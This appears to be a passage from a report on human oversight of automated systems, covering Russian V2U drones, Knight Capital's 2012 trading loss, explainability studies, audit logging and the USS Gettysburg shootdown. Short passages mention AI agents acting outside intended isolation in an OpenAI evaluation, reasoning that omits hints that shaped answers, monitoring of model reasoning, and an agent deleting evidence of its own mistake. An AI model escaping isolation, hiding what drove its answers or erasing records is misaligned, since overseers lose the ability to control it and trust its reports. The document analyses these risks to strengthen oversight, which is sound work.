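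That is hard to reconcile with Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), which reports that a pilot can fly the V2U through a mobile-phone modem. Russia has changed the design over time, so the two accounts may describe different batches. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said more generally that the drones of mid-2025 that used machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Much of the evidence on the V2U comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has to infer what the software does from wreckage and observed attacks.

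Ukrainian intelligence believes the V2U can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. An area limit then depends on accurate navigation, because a drone that mistakes one village for another will search the wrong place without its software registering a breach.

In May 2025, according to the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, seven V2U drones attacked in the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones. Or its programmers may have counted civilian vehicles as legitimate targets, since troops on both sides use them. Better image recognition would help only with the first problem. If the programmers did count civilian vehicles as targets, the drones stayed within their limits,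 and whoever set those limits is at fault.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through trades it never meant to make. The SEC, the US markets regulator, reconstructed what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without a person approving each one. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

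In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code to let its customers use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on an old trading function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter of executed shares no longer worked.

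SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it did not own the shares.

Several limits were missing or did not work:

- No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.
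- The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At an even pace, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second.
- Knight had no limit on the capital at risk across the whole firm that would automatically stop new orders.
- A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price did not apply to these orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

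Each trade happened too quickly for anyone to veto, but staff could have stopped the series at any point in those 45 minutes. From about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

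Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This started Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault. With a rule such as "disconnect first if positions exceed the limit and nobody can explain them", the technicians would not have had to find the cause under time pressure.

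The firm had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the regulator's first under its rule on market access.

### Circuit breakers

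Stock exchanges have automatic shutdowns called circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall halts it for the rest of the day. Other rules pause trading in a single stock for several minutes if its price moves too far too fast. Nobody has to diagnose the problem first, and the halt gives people time to think before trading resumes.

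Circuit breakers are triggered by price movements, so they would have been a poor substitute for Knight's missing limits. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. It accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, enough to trip many single-stock breakers. But a firm trading on this scale can lose very large sums on much smaller movements.

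The right quantity to limit was the size of Knight's own positions. If the firm had set a limit of $100 million, counting purchases and short sales together, the faulty server, trading at an even pace, would have reached it in about 40 seconds. If the losses had stayed in proportion, Knight would have lost roughly $7 million instead of $460 million.

Halting a system is a good response only when it does little harm. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, and a drone that has found no target can crash into an empty field, but a warship under attack needs a stop that shuts down only part of the system.

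### What testing can establish

Before letting a system act alone, its owner can test how often it makes mistakes, and the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons draw on such tests. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper bound. A drone that made no mistakes in 300 trials could therefore still attack the wrong target in up to 1% of missions. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2U drones a day. At 40 a day, a 1% error rate would mean one wrong attack every two and a half days.

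That calculation holds only if the trials resemble real missions. Suppose one mission in 1,000 passes over a crowded village market. If testers choose 300 missions at random, the chance that none includes a market is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. They can stage a market on purpose, but only if someone thinks of it, and an enemy will look for situations the testers missed.

Readable rules make a system easier to test. If a rule permits attacks only inside a box and only before noon, testers can try positions just inside and outside each edge, and times just before and after noon. They can then work out from the rule what should happen in every other case. An Aegis captain can check a doctrine statement in much the same way.

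A trained model has no such list of conditions. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer adjusted to fit examples, so it may succeed on two similar pictures and fail on a third. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. The model might also give no warning that its answers had become unreliable.

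Retraining adds another difficulty, because tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. Beskrestnov said that the Russians were training the V2U's AI as they used it. If so, their test results for one version would soon be out of date.

But Knight's losses show that readable code can fail just as badly. Power Peg was ordinary software, and a test in 2005 could have shown that its counter no longer worked. ARI argues that older rule-based systems at least allow engineers to trace a failure afterwards. The SEC traced Knight's failure to a missed server and a misplaced counter, but only after the money had been lost.

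It therefore makes sense to combine a trained model with simple rules. The model can recognise a missile launcher better than any short list of rules, while the simple rules restrict where, when and how many times the drone may attack. These restrictions limit the damage in situations the testers never tried, although they do not make the model more accurate.

### Enforcing limits from outside

A limit is much less useful if the fault it guards against can also disable it. Power Peg's counter was part of the program it was meant to stop, and a change to that program disconnected the counter. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. A separate program between SMARS and the exchanges could have counted the orders and cut the connection, whatever had gone wrong inside SMARS. The key that cuts the voltage to an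 Aegis ship's missiles is likewise independent of the ship's software.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted outside the isolation OpenAI had intended. A limit written into an agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them. When an action could do serious harm, a separate system that the agent cannot alter should enforce the limit, for example by refusing payments above a fixed total.

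Two safeguards can look independent but share a part that makes them fail together. If a drone's area limit and its automatic shutdown both rely on one satellite receiver, a single jammer can defeat both. A clock that disarms the warhead after 20 minutes would still work. A second person should also approve any increase in a limit, because someone under pressure to finish a mission or a day's trading has a reason to loosen it.

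Separate enforcement can stop a system that is working properly if it raises a false alarm. Owners may respond by raising the threshold until the shutdown almost never operates, and then nobody knows whether it still works. They should trigger it deliberately from time to time, when stopping the system is harmless. Knight went seven years without running the test that would have shown that Power Peg could no longer stop itself.

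## What operators need explained in each mode

An officer deciding whether to approve a missile launch wants to know why the computer chose that target. An engineer testing the software a year earlier, or an investigator studying a mistake a month later, may ask the same question, but they have far more time and can do different things with the answer. An explanation that suits one of them may therefore be useless to another.

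### Four kinds of explanation

"Explanation" can mean at least four things, which the bank's fraud software illustrates:

- How the system works in general. It compares each payment with past frauds, and it is unreliable for customers who joined recently.
- Why it made this decision. The customer has never bought from this shop or used this delivery address.
- How sure it is. It puts the chance of fraud at 83%.
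- What it will do next. It will block the payment in sixty seconds unless the analyst cancels.

The analyst could have any one of these without the others. The 83% gives her nothing to check, and it is misleading unless about 83 of every 100 payments with that score are fraudulent. She can see from the countdown how long she has to intervene, but not whether she should.

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles on what people need to know about AI systems. Developers needed information about a model's internal workings, and end users about its results and behaviour. Needs within each group also differ by control mode, because the mode determines what each person can still change.

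| Who needs it | How it works in general | Why this decision | How sure it is | What it will do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: the person approving | Learned in training | **Main need:** reasons to check against other evidence | Helps decide how hard to check | What approval will set off |
| On the loop: the supervisor | Learned in training, with the cases it handles badly | Only for exceptions | A warning when it is unusually low | **Main need:** present state, next action and time left to stop it |
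| Out of the loop: designers and commanders, beforehand | **Main need:** the limits within which it works | Examples from tests | Error rates from tests | What it does at a limit or without contact |
| Out of the loop: reviewers, afterwards | The version and settings in use | **Main need:** the reasons as they stood at the time | The figure at the time | What it did, and what it would have done next |

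A supervisor needs less explanation of the system's reasons than an approver does, but must be able to predict its next action. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier driving in a partly uncrewed truck convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle.

### One track with 36 seconds left, and with five

The slower missile in the earlier time-budget example flies 4 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second, or 583 knots. When the ship's computer has formed a track, the missile is 21.7 km away and the crew have 36 seconds to decide. If an officer has to approve the shot, an invented but useful display might read:

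For example, a display proposing to fire at track 2417 could show the operator that the track is heading for the ship at 583 knots, at a steady height of 4 m, and has not replied to three IFF queries. It could also show that all the measurements come from the ship's own radar, that a friendly fighter is due in the sector but its position is unknown, and that the operator has 36 seconds to decide.

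The fourth and fifth lines may be the most valuable because they show the officer where the proposal could be wrong. The officer has time to ask the fighter's controller where the fighter is, or to ask another ship for its own altitude reading. If the second radar puts the track at 400 metres, the case for firing becomes much weaker. The word "steady" also spares the officer from having to remember earlier altitudes, as the crew of the Vincennes had to do to tell whether the airliner was climbing.

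Thirty-one seconds later, the missile is about 12.5 km away and five seconds remain. An officer could read the same six lines in that time but could not do anything about them. If the computer will fire unless stopped, the display should shrink to something like this:

> FIRING AT TRACK 2417 IN 5 SECONDS
> Friendly fighter may be in this sector
> STOP

The middle line should appear only for an exception the crew have already agreed is a reason to stop, so that the supervisor has to recognise a situation instead of weighing evidence. The message should also stay on the screen after launch. If the interceptor flies for ten seconds and the crew can abort it until two seconds before impact, the supervisor has 5 + 10 − 2 = 13 seconds, which is what the rehearsed supervisor needed in the earlier example.

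If nobody can intervene, the captain needs the explanation before activating the rule. A useful explanation would describe which recorded friendly flights the rule would have matched, such as three of 1,200, all returning fighters with broken transponders. A reviewer would later want the rule, the values that met its conditions and the name of the person who activated it.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, begins with an imaginary attack too fast for any display to help the crew. An Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea is set to require an operator's permission before it engages. When the crew sound the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from hitting the ship. Montgomery, a Navy commander, argues that people will trust machines with such decisions only if the machines' actions are predictable, transparent and traceable. In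 her scenario, predictability could have helped the crew choose the mode beforehand, while traceability could have helped only after the attack.

### Rules and trained models

The invented doctrine statement from an earlier section applied to tracks that were close, fast, approaching and silent. If Aegis fires at a fighter under this rule, the computer can display the rule with the measured value beside each condition, such as 550 knots against a minimum of 500. The display then shows what actually caused the shot within the software. The rule would not have applied if the fighter had been flying at 490 knots.

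Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that its logic is similar to the system's own. They contrast this with a justification, which argues that a decision is correct without describing how the system reached it. A cited rule is faithful, but it leaves open why the captain chose 500 knots and whether the radar measured the speed correctly. Rules can also conflict, so the software may need an order of priority, and nobody can take in thousands of rules at once.

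A trained model has no such rule to explain its answer, and most of the numbers it learned in training have no individual meaning that a person could read. An engineer could print the model's whole calculation accurately, but nobody could use the printout. Operators therefore need a summary of the calculation, and that summary can be wrong even when the model's answer is right.

A model might correctly classify a track as a missile because of a pattern in the radar noise that happened to accompany missiles in its training data. If the display showed "flying at 4 metres" as the reason, that would be true and would be a good justification for the classification, but it would not be what the model based it on. The officer would have no warning that the model might fail when different weather changed the radar noise.

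Developers accept this problem partly because deep neural networks are often more accurate on complex inputs such as pictures. Rosenfeld and Richardson chart a general trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, but concede that it may be over-simplified. On a ship, a short list of rules may be nearly as accurate as a network when the inputs are only speed, height and course.

### Three ways to explain a trained model

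Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. For the blocked laptop payment, it might give the new delivery address +30, the price +12 and the customer's ten years with the bank −9. Some methods calculate the scores by altering the inputs and measuring how the output changes, and others trace the output back through the network.

These methods can expose a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe work in which the methods revealed that text classifiers relied on a document's heading instead of its content. But the scores don't always reflect what the model used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture a model supposedly used, by replacing the model's learned numbers with random ones. Some methods still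 produced similar highlights, so those highlights could not have depended much on what the model had learned. Other methods passed the test. A developer can run such tests before choosing a method, but an officer can't run them by looking at one highlighted image.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell the customer that the software would have let the payment through if it had been under £640. Anyone with access to the software can verify this by running it again with a lower amount, so the explanation is reliable in that narrow sense. But it is incomplete, because a familiar delivery address might also have changed the result. The bank has to choose which of several true counterfactuals to give, and it could choose one that hides a more embarrassing factor.

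The guarantee no longer holds if a language model invents the counterfactual without running it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to edit a case so that the models' own decisions would change. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little and the decision stayed the same.

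Language models can also write out their reasoning, either before answering or when asked later. This is the easiest explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of one of the company's models. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

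Reasoning written before the answer can also leave out factors that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning disclosed use of the hint in an average of 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but a fluent account that omits a factor is poor evidence that the factor played no part.

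A model's reasoning can be useful to a supervisor even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor given a model's reasoning detected bad behaviour much better than one given only its actions and answers. A supervisor has good reason to stop an agent whose written plan includes copying a customer list to a public website, but still has to check the agent's commands when the plan looks harmless.

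### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by giving people help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues reduced this over-reliance in their study of meal choices the same year.

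Military research has mostly studied displays rather than explanations of a single answer. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what these displays should show. They based it on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The model's first level covers the system's goals and intentions, the second its reasoning, and the third its projected outcome, including any uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes three research programmes that used the model, including one with a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. According to Konaev and colleagues, people understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, logic and possible outcome, but information about uncertainty did not increase their trust further.

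Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran one of the more informative experiments of this kind. Each of 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. A computer recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. In half of the missions, a basic display showed how the computer ranked the importance of speed, fuel and concealment. In the other half, a detailed display also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, so a careful reader could see if it had ignored the rain, for example. These were the results for the 64 students who received no information about the computer's confidence:

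| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

In 100 missions, 75 recommendations were right and 25 wrong. The detailed display raised the number of correct choices from about 82 to between 86 and 87. Nearly all the improvement came from students accepting more of the right recommendations. With either display, they followed about seven of the 25 wrong ones, even though the detailed display showed the evidence of the error. During practice missions without advice, the same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time and had taken about 14 seconds. Advice with the basic display therefore seems to have made them faster but no more accurate, though they had only 20 practice missions, all before the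 main test.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across six pooled experiments that used the same or a similar task. On average, detailed displays led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, perceive a lower workload and trust the system more, but did not help them reject wrong advice. Other results are somewhat better. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews the wider literature and includes a study in which people also rejected more wrong proposals. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), found a large average gain in accuracy and a medium one in speed.

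Higher acceptance can be valuable even if people catch no more errors. In the earlier comparison, *c* was the chance that a person notices a wrong action and *f* the share of right actions lost because a person refuses or delays them. The detailed display raised *c* only from 0.72 to 0.73 but cut *f* from 0.15 to 0.09. With the earlier invented harm values and 2% of proposals wrong, requiring approval with the basic display does 30 units more harm per 1,000 proposals than letting the computer act alone, but 578 units less with the detailed display. The students' rates would not carry over exactly to a ship, where errors are rarer and easier to miss, but the calculation shows that an explanation can justify requiring human approval by reducing needless refusals.

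### Why people miss the errors on display

One likely reason is that people use the explanation in place of the check it was meant to support. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, gave participants a calculator with which they could verify the advice, at a small financial cost. With a more detailed display, people verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have treated seeing a calculation as proof that it was right.

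The recommendation may also discourage scrutiny. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) showed 142 students the same kind of information with and without a recommended vehicle. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, but made people worse at judging whether the information was correct. Extra information improved accuracy significantly only when it came with a recommendation, so removing the recommendation could also remove that benefit. An approver with enough time could see the evidence first and the recommendation a few seconds later, though the experiment did not test this.

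People check advice more carefully when they expect mistakes. In an earlier experiment from the same group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the system was. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more detail helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable system but not from the more reliable one. If this holds outside the laboratory, explanations will do less to help operators catch the remaining errors as a system becomes more reliable.

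Confidence ratings, which could direct attention to doubtful cases, did not improve overall results in the 2024 experiment. For 67 of the students, the computer's advice also came with a rating of "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. They rejected 74% of wrong advice rated somewhat confident, but only 64% of wrong advice rated highly confident. They also accepted less of the right advice when the rating was lower. The ratings affected how readily the students accepted advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. An approver might still benefit from ratings if she had another source to consult in doubtful cases, which the students lacked.

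Letting people ask for more detail has not helped so far. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let students choose between the basic and detailed displays, their decisions were no more accurate than with either display fixed. The students chose detail in only 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission looked hard, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. In the second of the two experiments, 21 of 88 participants never chose it. Designers should not assume that operators will use an optional explanation.

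Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised workload. A more detailed display improved accuracy but did not eliminate the harm from the shorter limit. The Aegis example allows only five seconds, less than half that limit, so a full list of reasons would probably be of little use there.

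Explaining how a system works before the task begins takes no time during the task. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with eight seconds to act after an aid recommended a turn. The students learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. They followed its advice more often than students in an earlier study, and passed other ships at safer distances. Part of the improvement may have come from the aid itself, because the earlier version ignored those rules and students often refused advice that broke them. In a second experiment, confidence ratings again brought no benefit.

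Most of these participants were students with an hour or two of practice, but Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people need good control of their attention to use the extra information, and a tired sailor at the end of a watch may lack that control.

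### Does explanation matter less as autonomy rises?

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that the need for explanation depends on how closely a person and a machine work together. A remotely controlled machine needs no explanation, because it only carries out the operator's choices. They argue that a machine with full control needs none either, particularly if the reason for its decisions is obvious. The need is greatest in between, when a system advises a person who makes the final decision.

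An on-screen explanation is less useful when the operator has less time to intervene. With 36 seconds left, six lines of evidence could change the decision, and with five seconds, one line might. If the operator has no chance to intervene, no on-screen explanation can save the fighter, so designers' time would be better spent on the system's limits than on an elaborate display.

But the argument covers only the person working with the machine at that moment. Rosenfeld and Richardson also list designers, researchers and legal experts, who may spend a long time studying how a system reached its decisions. These people become more important when nobody reviews individual actions, because a mistake can repeat until somebody changes the system. For example, a manager who misunderstands the limits of a fraud score and lets the software run alone overnight may block hundreds of honest customers,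 while an analyst who misunderstands a single score may block only one.

Developers need tools that can reveal when a system gets good results for bad reasons, even if it has a long record of success. Rosenfeld and Richardson give the example of a medical system that doctors are willing to use as a black box because its past results are excellent. Such a record is better evidence than a persuasive justification, and some of the methods above produce little more than a persuasive justification. However, a record covers only the conditions in which the system has worked so far. The radar model that depends on a pattern in the noise could have a perfect record until the weather changes. A developer who found out what it was relying on could correct it first.

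Different audiences also need different explanations. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite security researchers who point out that an explanation meant for a designer can be dangerous if an attacker obtains it. An enemy who learned that a ship's automatic rule excluded anything slower than 500 knots could send slower missiles. The captain and an authorised reviewer need the exact threshold, but the public can judge whether the rule is acceptable from the kinds of target it covers and the conditions under which a captain may use it.

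## Records and audit after the decision

An *audit* is a review of recorded decisions by someone who did not make them. The reviewer may be an investigator studying one disaster or a bank employee checking last month's blocked payments. Both depend on records made at the time, because memory is unreliable. Several sailors on the Vincennes remembered an altitude that the ship's data tapes contradicted.

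Poor records can also lead an organisation to give a false account of what it did. The Department of Defense gave the 9/11 Commission an inaccurate account of how air defences had responded to the hijackings of September 11, 2001, partly because of "inadequate forensic capabilities", according to the department's inspector general. The inspector general warned that, despite later improvements, the department might have similar trouble after another major air incident.

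### What to record

This table shows what the bank might record when its software blocks the £900 laptop payment.

| Record | Example | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | £900, new delivery address, ten-year-old account | To check the facts and run the software again |
| Software and rule versions | Model 41, blocks above a score of 80% | The bank may have changed both since |
| Control mode | On the loop, sixty-second countdown | To know what happens if the analyst does nothing |
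| Known faults | Address-checking service offline since 14:02 | To judge how far anyone should have trusted the inputs |
| What the screen showed | Score and price, with the customer's history on a second page | To see what the analyst could have noticed |
| Recommendation | Block, score 83% | To separate the software's error from the analyst's |
| Human actions and times | Opened 14:10:05, closed 14:10:09, no veto | To see whether she had time to read it |
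| Outcome | Customer confirms the next day that the payment was genuine | To decide whether the block was right |

The bank should copy the inputs into the record instead of linking to the customer's file. If the customer later registers the new address, a reviewer who follows the link will find that address on file and wonder why the software flagged it.

The times also have to come from synchronised clocks. If the clock on the analyst's console is five seconds behind, a cancellation that arrived two seconds after the block will appear to have arrived three seconds before it. The reviewer would wrongly blame the software for ignoring a veto that came too late.

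The bank needs records of blocked payments to find honest customers whom the software blocked, and records of payments that went through to find frauds it missed. It should store all these records where neither the software nor the analyst can alter them. Otherwise, an AI agent with permission to delete files could delete the evidence of its own mistake, even by accident.

### What each control mode adds

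When a person has to approve each action, the record should include the reasons for approvals as well as refusals. A few words are enough, such as "customer confirmed by telephone", if the analyst enters them before she learns the outcome. Choosing reasons from a menu can become as automatic as approving. A reviewer can check the stated reason against the pages the analyst opened, since an analyst who gives "purchase history" as her reason should have looked at that history.

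A supervisor's missed chance to veto is difficult to record because an analyst who does nothing leaves no trace. The software therefore has to create an entry every time a veto window closes. The entry should show whether the analyst read the case and let it stand, never opened it, or tried to cancel it too late. Frequent late cancellations suggest that the window is too short. If most of the unopened cases come from busy hours, the bank probably needs more analysts.

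A system that acts alone needs a record of who set its limits, on what evidence, and who changed them later. If the bank lets its software block up to 300 payments an hour overnight, a reviewer should be able to tell whether someone calculated that number from past frauds or copied it from an older system. It also helps to record how close the software comes to the limit. If it has never blocked more than 40 payments in an hour, a limit of 300 would let a serious fault continue for some time.

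### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, track its performance after sale and monitor its use. Companies that provide or use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

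For most systems, the Act gives these purposes but does not list what a log must contain. For remote biometric identification, it requires the log to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match and the identities of the people who checked the result. The list omits what those people saw and how long they looked, so the log could prove that two officers confirmed a match without showing whether either compared the faces.

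Six months may also be too short. If software wrongly rejects someone for a job, they might learn of a pattern of similar rejections a year later, when the employer no longer has the logs. The duties will take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules and have the same exclusions.

### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. A year later, the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation, summarised in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Reporters have published more of its contents.

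The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the Truman's strike group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen. Members of the ship's combat information center team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

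This timeline, in Greenwich time, comes mainly from Air Force Times.

| Time on December 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its attack on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the radio network that shares the positions and identities of ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassign strike jets to defence |
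| Before 11:25 p.m. | The jets start returning, and the cruiser's crew believe that all friendly aircraft have landed |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires two missiles, and someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Almost five minutes after the first report | Until now, the strike group's battle watch captain, who can stop an engagement, has given no order to cease fire |

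Accounts of even this well-documented event disagree about the time of the first shot. At 11:25 p.m. in Greenwich it was 2:25 a.m. in Yemen, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m. local time, and another account puts it at around 3 a.m.

Several sources of information failed together. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been intermittently displaying out-of-date replies and omitting replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while the ship's helicopter was landing, and they restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. A new watch team had just taken over, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown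 contacts, which they mistook for anti-ship cruise missiles.

A team that didn't know about the fault would have misjudged what a missing reply meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five missiles and five friendly jets approach a ship. If the IFF equipment misses 2% of friendly replies, about 98% of the tracks with no reply are missiles. If it misses half of the friendly replies, an average of 2.5 jets also show no reply, and a third of the tracks with no reply are friendly. A team that still assumed the 2% miss rate would be far too confident that such a track was a missile.

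### Who decided, and what the Navy found

The investigation placed most of the blame on the ship's captain, Justin Hodges. It called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). It also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a clear one, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

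Other people could have prevented the shots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time but did not apply "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up about a mistake and persisting until someone responds. The investigators also thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, though he would have had to act very quickly because both launches came within about two minutes. Physical and psychological strain may have affected the cruiser's crew. According to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, they were part of a force that had been fighting off drones and missiles for several hours.

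Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed but unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the investigation. He wrote that one sailor on the Gettysburg had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, and that another recognised its radar signals. The second sailor reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. If Eyer is right, investigators would have needed a record of the captain's screen and the voices around him, as well as a recording of the correct identification, to tell whether the identification had reached him.

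Eyer adds that Aegis will not fire at an aircraft that has given a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard is weak because it relies on the same replies that were failing to get through. He says the software reached the ship with faults that nobody had told the crew about. If so, part of the mistake happened months before the captain's decision.

Navy officials confirmed that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They told reporters that since the incident the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. The money was for Aegis deficiencies in general, so the total does not show how much the software contributed to this shootdown. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, but the investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the condition of the IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances that made the decision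 to fire unreasonable.

### What remains unknown

The press accounts of the investigation do not specify the control mode. The criticism of the captain's decision suggests that he approved the shots, which would put a human in the loop. The ship also targeted a third jet without firing at it, as might happen if each launch needed approval. But the criticism could also apply to a decision to turn the firing key to green under Auto-Special, and the third jet may not have met a rule's conditions. Records of the active doctrine statements and the key's position would show which mode the ship was using.

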